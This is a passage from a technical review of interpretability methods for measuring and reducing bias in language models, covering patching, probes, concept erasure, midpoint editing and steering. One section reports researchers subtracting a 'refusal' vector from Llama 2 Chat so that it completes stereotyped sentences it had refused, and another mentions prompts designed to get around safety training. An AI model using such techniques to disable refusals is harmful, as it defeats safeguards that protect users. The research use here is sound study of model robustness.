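**a**′ = **a** + (**δ · d**) **d**

### Estimating the effect of a patch

Exact patching needs a new run for every activation that the researcher replaces, and *AtP* (2024) points out that a large model can have billions of candidates. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together:

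Δ ≈ ∇M(**a**) · **δ**

The gradient ∇M(**a**) lists how fast M changes as each number in the activation increases. For one pair of prompts, the estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for the whole model.

The formula assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose the activation is a single number a, and M = 4a − 2a². The slope at 0 is 4, so the estimated effect of moving from 0 to 1 is an increase of 4, twice the true increase of 2. Moving back from 1 to 0 lowers M by 2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 1 is zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to this kind of curvature and gives a correction for it.

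Errors this large occur in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two robot-control models and found no significant correlation in one of them (0.089). The errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so it makes sense to check the most important components exactly.

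### Controls for an intervention

Almost any large enough change to an activation will change the output, so researchers have to show that the effect depends on the particular direction. They usually do this by comparing it with random directions of the same length. For example, if adding 20 units along a "criminality" direction makes a model more likely to call a defendant guilty, they can add 20 units along each of a few hundred random directions to see how often the same thing happens by chance.

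Removing the projection on a random direction can be too weak a control for removing the projection on the criminality direction. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, an activation of length 100 has a projection of about 1.8 on a typical random direction. If its projection on the criminality direction is 20, removing that projection moves the activation about eleven times as far as removing the random one. Subtracting a random vector of length 20 would be a fairer comparison.

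Directions for other real concepts, such as illness or incompetence, are a stricter control than random directions, as they are when comparing cosines. If adding the "illness" direction produces as many guilty verdicts as adding the "criminality" direction, the effect probably comes from something the two share, such as valence.

Testing both signs separates an effect of the direction from general disruption. Suppose the probability of "guilty" is 0.30 normally, 0.50 after adding c**d** and 0.40 after subtracting it. Half the difference between the last two is 0.05, which is the part of the effect that reverses with the sign. Their average is 0.45, which is 0.15 above the starting point, so most of the 0.20 increase from adding c**d** doesn't depend on the sign. Testing several values of c also helps, because an effect that grows steadily from small values is more convincing than one that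 appears only when the text starts to break down.

Fluency checks matter because a damaged model can look unbiased. If a model repeats one word instead of answering "yes" or "no", the gap between its answers for Black and White names will disappear. Unrelated tasks can reveal less obvious damage. Siddique and colleagues checked for it with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

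The other tasks should include other kinds of bias. *Investigating Bias Representations in LLMs via Activation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a vector for racially biased answers also made a model's answers about gender and religion more biased. One answer gave a Muslim man's job as "terrorist". A researcher who tested only race would have thought the vector was specific to race. Spillover between overlapping directions, as in Kozlowski and Boutyline's semantic axes, may explain some results like this.

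### Where stereotypes are decodable and where they affect the answer

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with interventions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It uses a translated version of the Bias Benchmark for QA in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. This version covers age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not race.

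In one item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable using it. With no further information, Llama answered "grandfather" in English, Spanish and Dutch. Turkish was the only language in which it responded that it couldn't answer. With the added information that the grandson was struggling, Llama still answered "grandfather" in Dutch.

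For the probes, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used items in which the text contradicts the stereotype. They made two versions of each item, one ending in the correct answer ("grandson") and one in the stereotyped answer ("grandfather"). At every layer, they averaged the activations over the whole text and trained a logistic regression on 80% of the data to tell the versions apart. They tested it on the rest and scored it with macro-F1, which averages performance over the two classes and is about 0.5 at chance.

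In Llama, the score rose from around layer 8 and peaked at an average of 0.845 at layer 15. The peaks in Qwen and Gemma were 0.894 and 0.899, in layers 21 to 23. Scores were highest for socioeconomic status and lowest for sexual orientation. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance. In OLMo-7B, a model trained mainly on English, the peak averaged only 0.606 across the four languages (0.757 in English and an average of 0.556 in the other three).

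The researchers applied attribution patching to the residual stream after each layer to find where the information affected the answer. The metric M was the score of the correct option minus the score of its strongest competitor. One comparison used the same question with and without the sentence that settles it. The other compared cases where the target answer went against the stereotype with cases where it agreed.

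The estimated influence became detectable at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen and Gemma, and was highest at the final layer in all three. The probe peaked earlier than the influence did, by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that decodability and influence on the output need separate measurements.

### Does the probe detect stereotypes?

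In the probe's training data, every stereotyped answer was also wrong. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the answer contradicts the text, without representing anything about stereotypes. Items in which the text agrees with the stereotype would distinguish the two explanations:

| Who struggled, according to the text | Answer | Correct? | Stereotyped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandson | "Grandson" | Yes | No |
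| Grandson | "Grandfather" | No | Yes |
| Grandfather | "Grandfather" | Yes | Yes |
| Grandfather | "Grandson" | No | No |

The probes learned from pairs like the first two rows. A probe for stereotypes should score the third row higher than the fourth, while a probe for wrong answers should do the reverse.

The weak results for OLMo outside English fit either explanation. A model that performs poorly in Turkish will have trouble identifying which answer contradicts a Turkish text, and it may also have learned few stereotypes from Turkish. Shuffling the labels can't distinguish between these explanations because it destroys both patterns.

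The probe and the patching experiment also measure different things. The probe detects which answer a researcher has already added to the text, while attribution patching measures how the difference between two prompts affects the choice of an answer. So even if both are accurate, the distance between their peaks doesn't measure the delay between representing a stereotype and using it.

### Why influence peaks at the final layer

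Much of the peak in influence comes from how the patching is done. Replacing the residual stream at every token with its exact values from another run has the same effect at every layer, because everything the later layers compute depends on that stream. If the patch replaces only the last token's activation, it reproduces the other run's answer when applied after the final layer, because the model computes its next word from that activation alone. Patches at earlier layers usually have less effect because attention has not yet copied all the relevant information to the last token.

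For example, suppose three layers copy evidence to the last token and raise M by 2, 1 and 0.5. Patching the last token's residual stream after each layer changes M by 2, 3 and 3.5. The effect is largest after the third layer, although the first layer contributed the most.

Attribution patching only estimates these effects, but its estimate at the final layer should be fairly accurate, because little more than a normalisation and a linear step follows. The peak can come before the end of the model, since late layers sometimes counteract earlier ones, but the method would put it at the end for almost any difference between two prompts, whether or not the difference involved a stereotype. The figure of 36 to 53% is therefore mostly the distance from the probe's peak to the end of the model.

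Tumurchuluun and colleagues note that their percentages compare the layers where the signals peak, not where they first appear. Comparing the starting layers gives a different result. In Llama, probe scores began to rise at around layer 8 and influence became detectable at layer 11, a gap of about 9% of the model's depth. Patching only what each layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the whole stream, would show more clearly where the influence arises, because it would leave out what earlier layers contributed.

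### Removing individual latents

The study also used sparse autoencoders to look for individual latents involved in stereotyped answers. For questions that the text doesn't answer, the researchers compared each latent's activity on the stereotyped answer, such as "grandfather", with its activity on the alternative, "grandson". For each social category, layer and type of output, they kept the three latents with the largest difference.

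Of the 139 latents with descriptions from Llama-Scope, a set of autoencoders, 123 matched the right social category. The latents concerned things like pronouns, body weight and old age. This is unsurprising, because "grandfather" and "grandson" differ in age regardless of any stereotype about phones. These matches show that the latents represent social categories, but not that they link those categories to particular attributes.

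Tumurchuluun and colleagues then set one latent at a time to zero, rebuilt the activation without it and measured the change in bias on SHADES, a separate collection of stereotypes. They did this in English, Spanish and Dutch, because SHADES has no Turkish data. They counted a latent as stable across languages if the standard deviation of its effects was less than half their average size, and used the same rule for stability across social categories.

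| Autoencoders | Latents active at once | Latents tested | Stable across languages | Stable across categories | Average change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 50 of 32,768 | 535 | 18% | 0 | −0.055 |
| Gemma-Scope | 158 of 16,384 | 744 | 6% | 0 | −0.016 |
| Multilingual, Qwen | 26,893 of 32,768 | 702 | 6% | 0 | −0.0008 |
| Multilingual, Llama | 10,827 of 32,768 | 499 | 7% | 0 | +0.0002 |

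Some latents would pass the stability test by chance. If a latent's effects in three languages were independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, it would pass 7 to 11% of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. Three of the four results are no higher than that, so only Llama-Scope gives much evidence of effects that hold across languages. With six categories instead of three languages, fewer than 1% of latents would pass by chance, which partly explains the contrast between languages and categories.

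Removing a latent didn't reliably reduce bias. For disability, the average change was +0.280 with Llama-Scope and −0.090 with Gemma-Scope. Reductions were statistically significant in 9.6% of the tests with Llama-Scope and in 1.8 to 4.3% with the others. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would give about 2.5%. Latents that were stable across languages had larger effects on average in Llama-Scope, but not in either multilingual set. In Gemma-Scope, this pattern reversed for English and Spanish.

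The autoencoders may account for some of these differences. An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so using the rebuilt activation changes the model a little even when no latent is removed. If the baseline is the untouched model, those changes are counted as effects of removing the latent. The errors could be larger in Llama-Scope, which rebuilds each activation from only 50 latents. One latent among 10,000 or more may also have too little influence for its removal to matter. A comparison with randomly chosen latents would help to separate these explanations, but Tumurchuluun and colleagues don't report one. They point out that the autoencoders also differ in their training data, and that removing one latent may not remove a bias that the model represents in several places.

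### A gender direction from the model's own predictions

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, later published as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, computed a gender direction without labelling the texts by hand. They gave eight chat models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence indicated. In half the dataset, neutral words replaced explicit ones like "she". For each prompt x, the model's probabilities give a *disparity score*:

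s = P(female words) − P(male words)

Prompts with a score above 0.05 went into a female group, those below −0.05 into a male group, and the rest into a neutral group. For the female group, the researchers then computed a weighted average at each layer:

**v**_F = Σ s(**a** − **o**) / Σ s

Here **a** is the activation at the prompt's last token and **o** is the average activation for neutral prompts. A prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. They computed **v**_M for the male group in the same way, scaled both vectors to length one, and subtracted **v**_M from **v**_F.

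The neutral prompts affect the direction only because of the scaling. Without it, **o** would cancel in the subtraction and leave a difference of weighted means. If one gender's activations lie further from neutral, scaling stops that gender from dominating the direction.

To choose a layer, the researchers projected new prompts onto each candidate direction and checked whether the sign of the projection matched the sign of the disparity score. They gave mistakes more weight when the model's prediction was confident. They excluded the last 5% of layers and chose the layer with the smallest error from the rest.

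They then set each activation's projection to a chosen value λ:

**a**′ = **a** − (**a · d**) **d** + λ**d**

With λ = 0, the intervention removes the direction. A positive λ moves every text to the same point on the female side, and a negative λ does the same on the male side. The table compares the weighted method with an ordinary difference of means. "Bias" is the root mean square of the disparity scores, and r is the correlation between projections and disparity scores before the intervention.

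| Model | Bias before | Difference of means: r | Bias after | Weighted method: r | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
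| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The weighted method had a higher correlation in six models and tied in two. It also left less bias in six models. The correlation only loosely predicts how well the intervention will work, though Cyberey and colleagues regard it as a good guide. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B both had a correlation of 0.98, but bias fell to 0.32 in one and 0.02 in the other.

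The bias score counts some correct answers as bias. If a sentence contains "she" and the question is which gender the pronoun indicates, a confident answer of "female" is correct but raises the score. Part of the reduction in the score may therefore come from the model losing the ability to report a gender that the text states.

The correlation is also limited evidence of how the model infers gender. The researchers sorted and weighted the prompts by the model's output, then recorded activations at the token just before the answer. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, they used layer 37 of 40. A direction this late in the model may do little more than raise the scores of words like "female" and "she", which would be enough to produce a strong correlation with the output.

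Tests on other tasks help with this problem. On 1,200 sentences with a missing pronoun, positive values of λ made Qwen-1.8B more likely to choose "she", and negative values made it more likely to choose "he". When λ was near zero, a neutral pronoun was the most likely choice. However, these pronouns are close to the words that defined the direction.

The occupation test is more convincing. Cyberey and colleagues asked what job a person with a given name has in a given industry, using 100 women's names, 100 men's names and 100 gender-neutral names. Before the intervention, the largest gaps between women's and men's names in Qwen-1.8B's answers were for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare, and "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology. Removing the projection greatly reduced most of the common gaps. Since job titles weren't among the words that defined the direction, this suggests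 that the model had been using gender information along it when it answered. The study compares its vectors only with the difference of means, and a comparison with random directions would have been useful too.

Samples of longer text suggest that a value of zero along the direction isn't neutral. Asked to describe a woman called Tiffany, Qwen-1.8B normally described a devoted mother with earthy make-up who volunteers locally. With the direction removed, it described a muscular professional athlete with broad shoulders. The pronouns stayed female while the details moved towards male stereotypes, but this is a single sample, and the model's output varies each time.

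The researchers repeated the procedure for race, with sentences in African American English and in the mainstream English of White Americans. They asked models to guess the speaker's race from the dialect. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, removing the direction made the models about equally likely to answer "Black" or "White", and positive and negative values of λ shifted the answer in opposite ways. A direction computed this way could represent dialect, race or the answer words themselves. Testing it on names would help distinguish these possibilities.

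### From changing an answer to explaining it

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change its output even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction, because ordinary texts may differ far too little along it to matter. Suppose adding 20 units of criminality raises the probability of "guilty" by 0.20, but Black and White names differ by only 0.5 units. If the effect is proportional, this difference would change the probability by only 0.005. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) proposes using steering to test models for bias, since properties like gender bias are hard to measure through text inputs alone. To estimate how differently a model treats two groups, we have to combine the sensitivity measured by such a test with how much the groups' activations normally differ along the direction.

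Removing the direction comes closer to testing whether the model uses it, because removal takes away only what is already in the activation. If this changes the output more than comparable random changes do, the model was probably using something along the direction. If the output doesn't change, the model may still have used the concept, because it can use another copy elsewhere in the activation.

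Patching uses values from real runs, but copying only a projection can still mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers. One is −1 for text about a man and 1 for text about a woman, but later layers ignore it. The other is always 0 in ordinary text, but the model's score for "she" would rise by 5 for every unit of it. Take the direction **d** = (0.71, 0.71), which combines them, and apply four interventions to the activation for a man, (−1, 0):

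| Intervention | New activation | Change in the score for "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2**d** | (0.41, 1.41) | +7.1 |
| Remove the projection | (−0.5, 0.5) | +2.5 |
| Copy the projection from text about a woman | (0, 1) | +5 |
| Copy the whole activation from text about a woman | (1, 0) | 0 |

The model never uses the gender information in this direction, even though the direction distinguishes men from women perfectly and the first three interventions all change the output. They do so by setting the second number to a value it never has in ordinary text. Only copying the whole activation avoids this.

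Directions like this are a particular risk when researchers train a direction to maximize a patch's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared such patches with patches of whole activations, which require no training, and found that the two can act through different parts of the model. With the attention weights held fixed, patching whole activations kept 90% of its effect, whereas the extra effects of trained patches came largely from changes in those weights.

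Researchers can combine these methods to test a criminality direction. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 for "guilty" when the defendant has a name typical of Black Americans and 0.30 when the name is typical of White Americans. Copying the whole activation at the name from the run with the White-typical name into the other run lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.32, so most of the gap passes through that activation. Copying only the projection on the criminality direction instead lowers it to 0.36. The direction then accounts for about 40% of the gap, provided that directions for other disliked attributes account for much less and the result holds for names the researcher didn't use to choose the direction or layer.

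## Changing or removing the direction to reduce bias

If a direction accounts for part of the gap in how a model treats two groups, editing that direction every time the model runs should shrink the gap. Bolukbasi and colleagues did an early version of this in 2016, when they removed the gender direction from word vectors. The bias vanished by their own measure, but the vectors still contained a lot of information about gender.

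### What one removal left behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly female or male before the removal. A clustering algorithm, given no labels, sorted the edited vectors into two groups that matched the words' original lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. The results were similar for vectors that another team had trained to concentrate gender in a single number that users could delete.

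Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Suppose a word vector has two numbers, one for gender and one for caring versus manual work. If "nurse" is (−1, 3) and "carpenter" is (1, −3), deleting the first number leaves 3 and −3, which still separate the word that leaned female from the one that leaned male. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a system for screening CVs could use clues like these to learn to prefer men.

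Some of the remaining similarity is accurate, since nursing is a caring job, and an edit that hid this would damage the vectors. The clustering test can't distinguish stereotypes from accurate similarities, but it shows that gender information can remain even when the projection on the gender direction is zero.

### Repeated removal

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict gender, remove each vector's projection onto the classifier's weights, and train a new classifier on what is left. They repeat this until no new classifier does better than chance.

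After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, and clusters no longer matched the words' original gender lean. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-chosen directions, each the difference between a pair such as "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. However, a neural network with one small hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. The words closest to a profession also continued to reflect its original gender lean (a correlation of 0.73, down from 0.85).

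Removing gender directions can make a model less useful. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 28 professions from short biographies and measured how much more often they were right for one gender than for the other. With activations from BERT, removing the directions reduced the typical gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but also reduced overall accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Removing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute helps to predict the right answer. In a test on tweets, 80% of the happy ones were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. INLP cut the gap between the dialects from 0.45 to 0.15, but sentiment accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When both dialects were equally common in each class, accuracy fell by only one point. The classifier had presumably achieved much of its original accuracy on the unbalanced data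 by using dialect as a shortcut.

### Erasing a concept in one step

The worked example with criminal and law-abiding words shows why INLP needs many rounds. The average activation is (4, 2) for the criminal words and (0, 0) for the law-abiding words, and the classifier's direction is (1, 8). Removing that direction moves the criminal average to about (3.69, −0.46) and leaves the law-abiding average at (0, 0), so a new classifier could still sort about 83% of the words correctly. Removing the difference of means, (4, 2), puts both averages at (0, 0), so a new linear classifier could not tell the groups apart.

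*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested ways to remove gender information from word vectors. Removing the difference of means a single time hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP gave better results on the Word Embedding Association Test.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove the general rule. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest edit that achieves this. For two groups, the formula reduces to

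**a**′ = **a** − [**w · (a − m)** / (**w · δ**)] **δ**

Here **m** is the average over all texts, **δ** is the difference of means, and **w** is the weight vector from linear discriminant analysis. The edit uses **w** to measure how far a text lies to one side, then moves the text along **δ**. Belrose and colleagues apply the edit at each layer in turn to erase a concept from a whole network.

The guarantee that no linear classifier can recover a removed concept covers the usual training objectives, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, but not every way of scoring a classifier. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the two groups better than chance when their averages are equal. For example, if four texts about women score −3, 1, 1 and 1 along some direction and four about men all score 0, both groups average zero, but a cut-off at 0.5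 sorts seven of the eight texts correctly.

The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be undetectable across all professions but still detectable among nurses. For example, if women score 1 and men −1 among nurses, while women score −1 and men 1 among engineers, the averages for women and men are both zero. Anyone who knows that a text is about a nurse can still tell the nurse's gender from the score.

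Most importantly for language models, the guarantee doesn't cover non-linear classifiers, and the later layers of a model are non-linear. The network that recovered gender with 85% accuracy after INLP had a single hidden layer, and a language model has dozens that could recover it in a similar way.

### Moving the projection to the midpoint

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) introduced *affine concept editing* for the direction that governs whether a model refuses a request. To reduce bias with this method, researchers set every activation's projection onto a single direction to the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, instead of to zero.

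In the worked example, removing the projection on the difference of means moves the word at (4, 0) to (0.8, −1.6). The midpoint between the groups, (2, 1), lies along that direction, so midpoint editing adds (2, 1) back and moves the word to (2.8, −0.6). The table also includes LEACE and shows how far each edit moves activations on average, assuming equal numbers of criminal and law-abiding words.

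| Edit | New position of (4, 0) | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Full removal | (0.8, −1.6) | 13.25 |
| Midpoint editing | (2.8, −0.6) | 8.25 |
| LEACE | (5.2, 0.6) | 6.00 |

All three edits give both groups the same average, so they are equally effective at preventing linear classifiers from telling the groups apart. They differ in how unusual the edited activations are. The second number has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. Full removal puts the word 3.2 standard deviations below the law-abiding average on that number, while midpoint editing puts it only 1.2 below. Later layers learned to process activations in the normal range, so they are more likely to handle the midpoint-edited activation properly. LEACE moves this word the other way because the classifier's direction places it on the law-abiding side.

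Midpoint editing has a greater advantage over full removal when both groups lie far from zero. If the group averages were (14, 7) and (10, 5), midpoint editing would move each by 2.2 units. Full removal would move them by 15.7 and 11.2 units, mostly by subtracting a component that the two groups share.

### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested midpoint editing on hiring decisions. They gave models 111 real CVs from IT workers, varied the candidate's apparent race and gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

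Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points when they gave a plain prompt to the four open models they later edited. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no immediately. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

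The largest gaps in interview rates were 12 percentage points, and they always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity, an obvious possible cause, from Meta's company description left gaps of about the same size.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions using a separate set of synthetic prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. While a model read the real CVs, they moved the projections on the race and gender directions to their midpoints, at every token and every layer.

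After the edit, the gaps in all four open models were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from short artificial prompts, while the CVs were long and real, so this was a demanding test of transfer. Earlier work by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan (2025), which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed race from two smaller models with a different method. Those edits reduced bias by about half and generalised poorly from one prompt template to another.

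The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee because it divides by the standard deviations. In the worked example, the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so dividing turns (4, 2) into (2, 4). After midpoint editing along that direction, the group averages still differ by (2.4, −1.2), which a linear probe could detect. The edit could therefore remove the bias in hiring while leaving race decodable.

### The college test

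CVs can contain clues to race even without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to CVs without names. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory), and they chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the same edit to the models' activations largely closed the gap.

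A college also signals prestige and social class, so the original gap might not have been about race. Karvonen and Marks think it was. They consider the edit's success their best evidence, because the race direction came from prompts unrelated to these colleges. This is reasonable, but names also carry information about class, and a direction computed from them may include it. Editing directions for class or prestige by the same amount would help distinguish the explanations.

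### What the edit cost

Karvonen and Marks measured the edit's side effects with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and with the share of all candidates each model accepted. The figures are percentages from before and after the edit.

| Model | MMLU score | Accepted, plain prompt | Accepted, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
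| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

MMLU scores fell the most for the two Gemma 3 models. These models also have unusually large activations, which may be why setting the projections to zero made them unable to give valid answers in preliminary tests. Full removal did not cause this problem in Gemma 2 or Mistral.

The edit made Gemma 3 12B more lenient in general, as well as correcting bias. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias, but that would explain less than half of this model's increase. With equal numbers of candidates in each group, raising the less favoured group's acceptance rate to match the other's would close a 12-point gap and increase the overall rate by only 6 points. The overall rate rose by 13.5 points.

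This leniency doesn't explain why the gap closed. If a name changes the log-odds of acceptance by a fixed amount, raising the acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67% would only shrink a 10-point gap to about 9 points.

The plain prompts may also have revealed so little bias because Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with them, compared with 40% with detailed prompts. By the same arithmetic, a difference in log-odds that produces an 11-point gap around 40% would produce a gap of only about 5 points around 87%. The observed gap was 2 points, so the high acceptance rate may account for some of the contrast but not all of it.

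### When the bias changes direction

Research from 2026 supports the finding that models often favour women and Black candidates, though this depends on the setting. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) studied 29 models and found an advantage for both groups and a penalty for disabled candidates. Alignment training had shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and their representations of gender and race towards higher odds. Editing only the representations of race and gender may therefore leave the penalty for disability unchanged.

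*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that non-White candidates had an advantage when the job advertisement used inclusive language and a disadvantage when it used coded language about cultural fit.

Midpoint editing has an advantage over adding a fixed vector when the group a model favours varies between advertisements. Suppose a researcher finds that a model prefers Black candidates and adds a vector that makes it treat them less favourably. The same vector would increase the bias for an advertisement that already puts them at a disadvantage. Midpoint editing removes the difference between the groups along the direction, so it can work whichever group the model would have favoured.

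### Steering and refusal in Llama 2

Other researchers have computed directions from biased and unbiased answers instead of from groups of people. In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) used this approach to provoke bias and test the model's robustness. For gender, race and religion, they averaged the differences between activations for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. They then added the result at layer 10 while the model completed sentences like "The Black man worked as a …".

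Llama 2 7B Chat refused, calling the prompts offensive, even with much larger multiples of the vector. It completed the sentences about race and religion only when Lu and Rimsky also subtracted a vector for refusal.

Adding the bias vectors led to refusals, even though all three had negative cosines with the refusal vector and so moved activations away from refusal at that layer. Later layers apparently detected the bias and produced the refusals.

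Some completions also raise doubts about the vectors' labels. With the race vector added and the refusal vector subtracted, one completion described a Black school principal and children who were victims of the school's racism. That output could reflect racism as a topic as much as a stereotype about Black men. With the gender vector, both the man and the woman "worked as a doctor". Most of the evidence is single completions, so it can't establish how often either result occurs.

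Lu and Rimsky also found that the cosine between the gender and race vectors was about 0.8 in the chat model and much lower in the base model, before fine-tuning. They suggest that training with human feedback may have made the model lose some of the distinction between kinds of bias. But the cosine could also have risen without any such loss, if training added a shared component, such as "this is something to refuse", to both vectors and left their distinct components intact. For example, if two vectors share a component of length 2 and each has its own component of length 1, with all three components at right angles, their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8.

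### Steering towards less biased answers

Siddique and colleagues used steering to reduce bias in Mistral 7B Instruct, with a separate vector for each of eight topics. They tried different strengths on validation questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) and chose a multiple of 1.6, because larger values began to make the model worse at answering questions.

They compared steering with instructing the model to be fair and unbiased, fine-tuning it on the same data, and Self-Debias, in which the model checks its own candidate answers for bias. They also tested transfer to StereoSet, which measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences, and to CLEAR-Bias, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives averages over topics, and higher is better throughout.

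| Method | BBQ | StereoSet | CLEAR-Bias | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.1 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 50.7 |
| Instruction | 61.1 | 67.3 | 73.7 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | – | 70.1 | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 71.6 | 76.8 | 46.8 |

Steering did best on BBQ and CLEAR-Bias, and it lowered MMLU scores the least. It raised the StereoSet score by only about 1 point, and the score for religion fell from 87.6 to 83.5. Religion was also the only BBQ topic on which steering did worse than both the instruction and fine-tuning, so the religion vector was probably a poor one.

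The alternatives may have been unusually weak. The fine-tuned model scored close to the 25% that guessing would get on MMLU, so it had lost almost all of its measurable general knowledge. Better settings might have avoided this, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

The average BBQ score can also rise because the model declines to answer more often. Half the questions in the full dataset are ambiguous, so "can't answer" is correct, and the text gives the answer to the other half. Suppose a model scores 30% on the ambiguous half and 75% on the rest, for an average of 52.5%. If steering makes it say "can't answer" more often, the scores might become 70% and 60%. The average rises to 65%, although the model has become worse at answering questions when the text gives the answer.

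### Steering only when a classifier detects bias

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, tried to avoid this problem by steering selectively. They used a linear classifier on the activation at the last token of the prompt to estimate whether the model would give a biased answer. If the classifier predicts a biased answer, the method adds the difference between the mean activations for unbiased and biased answers, computed from 110 pairs. They tested it on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

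They also tried adding the vector to every prompt, which shows what the detector contributes. The table gives results on BBQ for four of the models. The bias score is for ambiguous questions, and zero means that the model doesn't favour stereotyped answers over anti-stereotyped ones. (The two Vicuna models are missing because the paper prints identical results for both with the vector always on, which is probably a copying error.)

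| Model | Accuracy: unmodified | Always steered | Steered on detection | Bias score: unmodified | Always steered | Steered on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2 | 39.3 | 46.3 | 2.44 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 74.0 | 5.86 | 0.05 | −0.82 |
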